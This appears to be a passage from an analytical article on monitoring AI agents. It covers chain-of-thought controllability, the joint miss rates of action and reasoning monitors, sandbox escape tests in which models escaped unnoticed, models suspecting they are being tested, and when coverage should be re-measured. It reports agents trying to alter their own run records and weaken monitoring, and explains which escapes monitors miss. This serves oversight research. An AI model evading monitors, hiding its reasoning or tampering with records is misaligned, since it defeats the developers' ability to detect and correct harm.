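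Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, although the effect levelled off, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut controllability more than tenfold in one open model. Telling models that they were being monitored or evaluated raised their control slightly. These results were reassuring at the time, and OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released that month, controlled only 0.3% of its 10,000-character chains of thought, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

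But the test measures how well a model follows an instruction, and a misaligned model would be following its own aims. Omitting one incriminating fact may be easy even for a model that struggles to write 10,000 characters in lowercase. OpenAI acknowledges that the test could overestimate or underestimate controllability for this reason. It also says that low controllability doesn't guarantee that monitoring works, because reasoning can become uninformative in other ways.

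AISI's December results are less reassuring because newer models had more control over their reasoning. Those models still had trouble controlling very long reasoning, which fits OpenAI's finding and suggests that a reasoning monitor will work best on tasks that need a lot of written reasoning.

OpenAI's own view has also changed. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how different stages of a model's development affect controllability and the ability to reason without writing:

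- Better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves reasoning without a chain of thought. So do some changes to the model's architecture.
- Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

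The finding on reinforcement learning is in the opposite direction from the March finding. Both can be true, since the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. So a developer can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low, or that controllability will change steadily from one model to the next. One member of the group of Chen, McCarthy and colleagues remarked that more recent Claude models had lower controllability than earlier ones, and suggested that more reinforcement learning and less training pressure on the chain of thought might explain it.

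### Escapes that an action monitor didn't catch

AISI's sandbox test also compared how often different models got past an action monitor. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A still newer model, which AISI calls only DERWENT, did so in 32%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards turned off.

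The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. With those included, the share was about 16%. An earlier model that never refused could have reached almost 15%, so the rise may be much smaller when measured over all runs. A miss rate should exclude refusals because it concerns harmful attempts, but an estimate of expected harm should include them, as long as the deployed model would refuse as often as the tested one.

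The 45% is the share of attempts that both succeed and go unnoticed, so it isn't a miss rate either. If an earlier model escaped in 30% of its attempts and a newer one in 90%, and the monitor missed half of the escapes both times, undetected escapes would rise from 15% to 45% of attempts with no change in the miss rate. AISI's figures could reflect models that are better at escaping, a monitor that catches a smaller share of escapes, or both. More undetected escapes are a problem whatever the explanation, but an older miss rate would be wrong only if the share of escapes that the monitor misses had changed.

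The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, possibly because complicated attempts leave more evidence. If so, when a company removes the easy ways out of a sandbox, fewer attempts would succeed and the monitor would catch a larger share of those that do. The 45% would then apply only to weakly protected sandboxes, not to sandboxes in general.

### Models that suspect a test

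A model may also behave differently in a test than in deployment because it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

The model might consider that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't mean that suspicion changed its behaviour in 96% of runs. But such a high rate leaves the developer with few runs for comparison. If the agent didn't mention the possibility of a test in only 40 of 1,000 harmful test runs, and the monitors jointly missed none of those 40, the 95% upper confidence limit on the joint miss rate for such runs would be about 7%.

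A model may also suspect that it is being tested in runs where it makes no such remark. Apollo Research (2026) argues that awareness of being tested undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that it will become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at concealing it. Evaluators mainly detect it by reading the chain of thought, so as the chain of thought becomes less informative, the reasoning monitor detects less and the developer becomes less able to tell whether its tests are representative.

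A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. When AISI earlier tested whether models would undermine safety research, the results were encouraging, but it did not conclude that the models would never do so. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that test awareness had affected the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated. The incidents with Mythos 5 support this, since the model wrote about simulations while affecting real systems.

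Test results can also depend on what an agent knows about its monitors. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. If deployed agents can learn about the monitors from company documents, a test in which agents don't know about them may overestimate what the reasoning monitor catches. Running the same tasks with and without that information would measure the difference.

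### What a new model does to a combined claim

The joint miss rate is the action monitor's miss rate multiplied by the conditional miss rate, and a new model can change both. The first row below uses the earlier example, in which the monitors each miss 10% and jointly miss 2.5%. The other rows show possible results for a successor model with the same monitors.

| | Action monitor misses | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate |
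|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning reveals less | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Actions reveal less | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Both reveal less | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Reasoning reveals less, actions reveal more | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |

If the action monitor's miss rate and the reasoning monitor's miss rate on those misses both double with a new model, the joint miss rate quadruples, for example from 2.5% to 10%. A developer that kept using the old figures would then claim 97.5% coverage for a pair that catches 90%. A developer that retested only the reasoning monitor, on the action monitor's old misses, would estimate a joint miss rate of 5%, half the true figure.

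AISI's headline results come from different models, so they don't clearly show that both views are weakening in the same model. The large gain in reasoning without writing came from Astra, and the 45% of undetected escapes came from Mythos 5.2. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was harder to monitor from its chain of thought but easier to monitor from its actions alone, as in the last row of the table. The joint miss rate in that row still rises because the improvement in the action monitor doesn't make up for the loss in added detection, but it could equally fall with slightly different numbers.

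There are still good reasons to expect the two monitors' failures to be connected. A more capable model may be able to plan without writing the plan down and also carry it out with fewer suspicious actions. Agents can also interfere with evidence that both monitors use. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with it, so the reasoning monitor was still useful where a developer might worry about the action records.

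Models can also become harder to monitor while doing less harm. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) compares this trade-off to a seesaw. If a new model attempts half as many harmful actions but the joint miss rate quadruples, twice as many harmful actions get past the monitors. If it attempts a tenth as many with the same rise in the miss rate, 60% fewer get past. A developer therefore needs to estimate both how often the new model misbehaves and how often the monitors miss it, and it can't work out how often the model misbehaves from flags alone.

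### When to measure again

A coverage claim should name the model, monitors and settings that the developer tested, because changing any of them can make the estimate out of date. The main changes, and what the developer would need to do about them, are:

| Change | New measurement needed |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the current one | The new version does the test tasks, and both monitors judge every run |
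| A new monitor model, prompt, threshold or later filter | Both monitors judge the stored harmful and harmless transcripts again |
| Longer tasks, new tools or wider permissions | New proxy cases with the same lengths, tools and permissions |
| Agents receive different information about monitoring | The same tasks with the new information |
| An incident unlike any proxy case | A back-test on the incident, and new proxy cases that share its unusual features |

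Stored transcripts are enough for the second change, because the agent stays the same, but not for a new model. Monitors run on the old model's transcripts will have much the same miss rates however the new model behaves, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that nothing has changed.

Further training belongs in the first row even if the company keeps the model's name. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, as a goal still to be reached. Under this approach, a developer would need current estimates of its monitors' performance both at release and during training, when agents may already be using tools inside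 the company.

Repeating a large test after every change would be expensive. Controllability and reasoning without a chain of thought are cheaper to measure, and OpenAI has included controllability in its system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking. A sharp rise in either is a good reason to repeat the full test, but stable results don't justify skipping it, because neither measures what the action monitor sees or how the two monitors' misses overlap.

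A small version of the joint test can also detect a large change. Suppose the old model's joint miss rate was 2.5%. The developer gives the new model 100 independent test tasks and orders a full test if the monitors jointly miss six or more. The chance of triggering a full test is about 4% if the rate is still 2.5%, 38% if it has doubled to 5%, and 94% if it has risen to 10%. A developer that relied on such tests could therefore replace its model several times, pass each check, and end up with a joint miss rate well above the one it still reports. A slow rise would be easier to detect if the developer compared every new model with the original estimate and pooled the results of small tests run on the same model.
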